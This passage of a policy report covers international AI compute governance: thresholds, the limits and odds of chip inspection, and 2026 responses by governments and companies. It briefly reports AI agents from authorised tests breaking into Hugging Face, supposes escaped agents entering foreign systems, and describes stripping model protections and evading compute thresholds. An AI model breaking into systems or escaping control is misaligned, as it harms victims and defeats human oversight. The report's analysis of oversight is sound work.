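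An agency could lower its compute threshold regularly. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that an expert panel do this whenever a model matches earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less compute. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament.

But some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, because the largest models use more compute each year and the present limit will cover too many companies. A rising threshold keeps regulators' attention on the few most advanced models. Lowering the threshold over time instead keeps a particular dangerous ability under control, but inspectors then have to search many more buildings. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325, and above 0.1 MW at between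 10,000 and 30,000.

Governments could try to slow the fall by restricting research into better training methods, as MIRI proposes, but this would be even harder to check. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half the innovations behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than 8 H100s. Testing whether an idea works at full scale often takes larger experiments, which would be easier to notice. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce research on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mainly because most people obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative, and it would matter less if AI systems took over most of the research, since they are easier to copy and hide than scientists.

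### What counting chips would miss

Some of the dangers need little compute. The six layers would oversee work that uses thousands of chips for several months. At least three kinds of risk could escape them:

- Open-weight models already in circulation: Smaller ones run on an ordinary computer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's protections within minutes, which no power meter would reveal.
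- Small specialised models: A model trained only on biological data might help design a pathogen while using far less compute than a chatbot. An agency could lower its threshold to include such models, but would then have to monitor many university laboratories.
- Misuse of permitted systems: Inspectors could confirm that a company trained an approved model on approved data without learning that a customer later used it to attack a hospital. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also came from a company's own authorised tests.

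A company could also evade a compute threshold by training a large model in secret, never releasing it, and using its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. An agency that checked the smaller model's training compute would find nothing wrong.

For these dangers, DNA screening, secure hospital networks and monitoring of customers would do more than a chip inspectorate. An inspectorate could even concentrate power further if it let a few chip-making countries switch off everyone else's computers. Baker and colleagues propose reducing that danger by requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

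### Whether imperfect checks are enough

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verification is "practically impossible" on a technical level. He argued that states keep their most advanced projects secret, and that the technology spreads quickly, has both civilian and military uses, and can be part of many other systems.

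Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, calls AI "just distributed computing" and thinks that controlling it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. Recent training methods give his argument some support. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. A developer could also disguise a training run of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP as 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP, according to one study. But the start-ups' models are much smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether scattered training can keep up with frontier training.

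The sceptics are probably right that no agency could keep an ability out of reach forever. Baker and colleagues accept this, but think verification could keep the most advanced models under oversight long enough for others to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Governments would therefore need an agency that could catch large violations, but it would not have to catch every small one.

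Nuclear inspectors cannot make cheating impossible, but they make it likely to leave evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends the same aim for chips. A state's laboratory could defeat the protections on a single chip, but doing this to the thousands needed for a large model would be very expensive. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip at once.

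Inspectors would also have to find a large violation before the training run ended, because the run produces a file that its owner can copy and hide. If they found the data centre ten days after a 90-day run ended, they could shut down the chips and still not recover the model. If they checked every 30 days and a run began just after one visit, they would visit twice more before its last day. With a 50% chance of discovering the run on each visit, they would have a 25% chance of missing it both times.

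Those odds might deter a company, but a government that expected a decisive advantage could accept them, especially if it doubted that anyone would punish it. Inspectors will also find ambiguous signs, such as an unexplained rise in electricity use. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating, and then demanding a temporary shutdown of the chips if suspicion remains. With a 90-day run, these steps would have to take days or weeks. By contrast, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not vote to report that finding to the Security Council until September 2026.

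## How governments and companies have answered the proposals

An international agency would have only the powers that states gave it, so what governments have signed or refused is better evidence of its likely powers than any proposed design. In the second half of 2026, governments founded one AI organisation, issued two joint declarations and began to set up a channel through which the United States and China could warn each other about incidents. The declarations and the channel do not limit how capable a model may become or give foreign inspectors the right to enter a data centre.

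### The United States

American officials rejected global governance of AI at the Delhi AI summit in February 2026 and at the UN Security Council. According to Chatham House, a London institute that studies international affairs, they did so because the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home whenever it chooses, so it has no incentive to constrain them through an international agreement.

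The administration has asked little of these companies at home either. The White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls and outside auditors, is voluntary. A government that doesn't bind its own companies is unlikely to let an international body do so. That could change if Congress passed strict rules, because American companies would want their foreign competitors to bear the same costs.

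The United States does cooperate with other countries on the AI supply chain, through a coalition it leads called Pax Silica. According to Chatham House, the coalition rests on shared interests in secure supplies and economic advantage rather than common principles. Trager and Belfield both want countries that make chips to withhold them from states that regulate AI badly, and a coalition of this kind would be well placed to organise that. So far, however, Pax Silica's stated purpose is to protect its members' supplies, not to enforce AI safety.

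### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States has rejected global governance of AI but has not ruled out direct talks with China. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping went further at their summit in Washington later that month. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's foreign ministry still used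 "AI" in its account.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave more detail in a speech in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident.

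Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

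This is the kind of agreement Amir expected rivals to reach, but it is still vague. Officers are "involved" whether they approve each strike or switch a system on in the morning and watch it work. Neither leader has publicly explained which actions count as major or how either country would check the other.

The Shenzhen meeting can count as the promised November exchange only in a loose sense. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue where officials compared tests or agreed on how the channel would work. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

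The missing details matter greatly for a hotline. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, gives the best reason to settle these questions early. He writes that if escaped American AI agents entered sensitive Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

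The two governments were still competing over chips. On 16 November the United States announced new controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Exporters now need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day the leaders met, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

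### China's new organisation

China has put more effort into a new institution than the United States has. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. China had proposed the body only a year earlier, whereas the IAEA's Statute took effect more than three years after Eisenhower's speech proposing that agency.

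Countries can agree on a treaty faster when it requires little of them. China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance, a description that could fit a regulator, a development agency or a conference secretariat. The founders probably did not intend it to inspect Chinese laboratories. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

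WAICO probably appeals to poorer countries as a way to get computing power, data and other AI infrastructure. Many governments in the global South care most about getting these things, and they depend on American or Chinese technology to do so. An organisation that helped them could be valuable to its members and still do little about a dangerous frontier model.

### The September call for control

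The governments most willing to discuss an oversight body are mostly those without a leading AI company. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. There were 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). By the next day the list had grown to 21 countries and the European Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

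The signatories, who included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, made three requests:

- AI companies should test every frontier model before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN member states should consider a new institution to set standards, help verify compliance and call governments together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

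Støre compared the possible institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text is more cautious, calling on states only to "explore" creating one. The text is not binding and does not say which capabilities would trigger a meeting, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports. It also does not call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

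The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. An inspectorate formed only by the signatories would therefore have had few frontier developers to inspect.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions. This would be quicker than a treaty against any company within reach of American or European courts, but it would do little about a secret state project or a developer in a country that refused to cooperate.

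### Singapore's framework convention

Five days after the September call, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. In *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, Garekar (2026) explains that such a treaty would set out general principles and create institutions for cooperation, as the UN's climate convention does. States could negotiate the detailed obligations later.

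Balakrishnan was worried about loss of control, terrorists with biological weapons, and political and economic disruption. He thought the world might also need an AI institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates technical standards for communications. But he said it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake for companies. He wanted every state, including those without advanced models, to have a meaningful say.

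A framework convention would be easier to sign than a finished set of rules, because governments could agree on principles while they still disagreed about inspection. But binding limits could come years later, after AI had changed a great deal, and might cover only some countries. States adopted the climate convention in 1992 without binding limits on emissions. The first such limits came five years later, in the Kyoto Protocol, and covered only richer countries.

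### The Paris Call and the EU ministers

French President Emmanuel Macron instead brought companies and governments together in a remote meeting on 9 November 2026 and published the result as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Nine governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face, the victim of July's break-in.

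The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits its signatories to developing a common framework for testing frontier models and publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They will also share timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and they recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even when it crosses a border. If governments acted on that last point, it could help a foreign company attacked by an escaped agent.

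The Paris Call is more cautious about new institutions than the September statement. It relies on safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, and its signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This may explain why France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed it when they had not signed the September statement. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, stressed after the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

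Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the declaration, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes, but Bessent did join the meeting, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. The United States was therefore willing to listen to its allies' plans but not to sign them, even though they were voluntary.

Critics immediately objected that the declaration was voluntary. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. The declaration has no timetable or penalties, so the first test will be whether the signatories publish comparable results.

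EU ministers raised the idea of a binding agreement again on 1 December. Hungary's technology minister said that the EU should speak with one voice and initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which summarises a report by Politico. Estonia's minister instead emphasised propaganda and autonomous weapons, Poland's wanted more investment in defence against cyberattacks, and Germany's said that Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers. These were statements by individual ministers, not a common EU negotiating position.

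The United Kingdom may have the next good opportunity to turn such statements into a negotiation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which neither declaration brought in.

### The United Nations

The UN has so far created a scientific panel that assesses the evidence for governments and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss AI. Chatham House doubts that the UN can go much further, because it generally cannot override its members on technology, lacks technical staff and faces spending cuts. The UN also tends to negotiate by consensus, which weakens agreements until nobody objects.

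The General Assembly was due to take up AI on 15 December 2026. It could start talks on the institution that the September statement describes, but it could not make the United States or China join.

António Guterres has kept good relations with both camps. He welcomed the September statement and attended the signing of WAICO's founding agreement. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will need the support of the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a candidate. The winning candidate is unlikely to have promised an agency with strong powers over either country.

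### The companies

Leading AI companies have supported more international coordination than the US government has. On 21 September, OpenAI called on the United States to lead a coalition on AI standards, according to *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026). Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke at the Security Council.

The companies' commitments under the Paris Call are more useful evidence than their speeches. They agreed to maintain ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This covers an important gap, because July's break-in came from internal tests. They also agreed to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company could probably comply without changing what it does now.

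In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the employees did not ask for a pause. They argue that no single company or country can slow the research alone.

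The industry is divided. Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the whole industry did not need to slow down. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be another way to set common rules, but it has no track record yet, and its rules would not cover the models of a large developer that refused to join.

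Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer making general promises to being inspected. As Chatham House points out, competition rewards secrecy and speed, and regulators lack the computing power and staff to examine frontier models on their own. A company that offers to help write standards may want safer AI, and may also expect to influence what the standards require.

### Which functions each side accepts

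The table compares the main positions. A party that did not sign a declaration has not necessarily rejected it, since both declarations remained open to new signatories.

| Function | United States | China | September signatories | Paris Call signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Talks with China on risks | Talks with the US on risks | Expertise for every region | Public store of test results |
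| Incident reporting | Channel with China | Channel with the US | Shared reports | Shared reports and early warnings |
| Common tests | Expects to exchange methods with China | Expected to exchange methods, according to Bessent | Mandatory tests before release | Common framework |
| Binding standards | Rejects global governance | Founded WAICO, with general aims | UN members should explore a body to set standards | Left to national authorities |
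| Inspection | No offer | Resists outside access to models | UN members should explore verification | Independent evaluators, with conditions |
| Limits on development | None; a human role in military decisions | None; a human role in military decisions, according to Bessent | No slowdown requested | Shutdown mechanisms, but no limit on capability |

The first three functions have broad support, but support for the later ones is much weaker. The first three require little and let each side choose what to share. Binding standards would limit what a government could let its companies do, and inspection would show outsiders what those companies had built.

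### Distrust or disagreement

Distrust between rivals is the most obvious explanation for this pattern. A government that believes its rival will cheat or steal its secrets can still use a hotline, but it will not open its data centres. The chip controls that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting fit this explanation well, as does the agreement on military AI, in which both leaders accepted a principle but neither offered a way to check compliance.

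Disagreement about the danger, or about whether governments should put any pressure on AI companies, is a better explanation than distrust of China for why the United States stayed out of the Paris Call. The text was voluntary and gave Chinese officials no access to anything, and several of the United States' closest allies had signed it. Chatham House argues that international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk, and the EU ministers' differing priorities suggest that even close partners do not yet have one.

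Most of the countries behind the September statement have no frontier developer, so an inspectorate would place few burdens on their companies. They might support it even if they feared AI no more than the US government does, which complicates both explanations. But the light burden cannot fully explain their support, because Canada signed the statement and is investing heavily in its own AI company, Cohere.

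The timing is some evidence that disagreement matters. The break-ins of mid-2026 gave governments new reasons to worry, and within about two months the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for incidents while still competing over chips. But they were also reducing tariffs and extending a trade truce in the same period, so better relations may partly explain the agreement.

If states mainly distrust one another, better verification should make them more willing to accept limits, but joint tests and shared incident reports should help more if they mainly disagree about the danger. Inspections would require progress on both problems, because a government must believe that the danger justifies the intrusion and trust the inspectors to keep its secrets.
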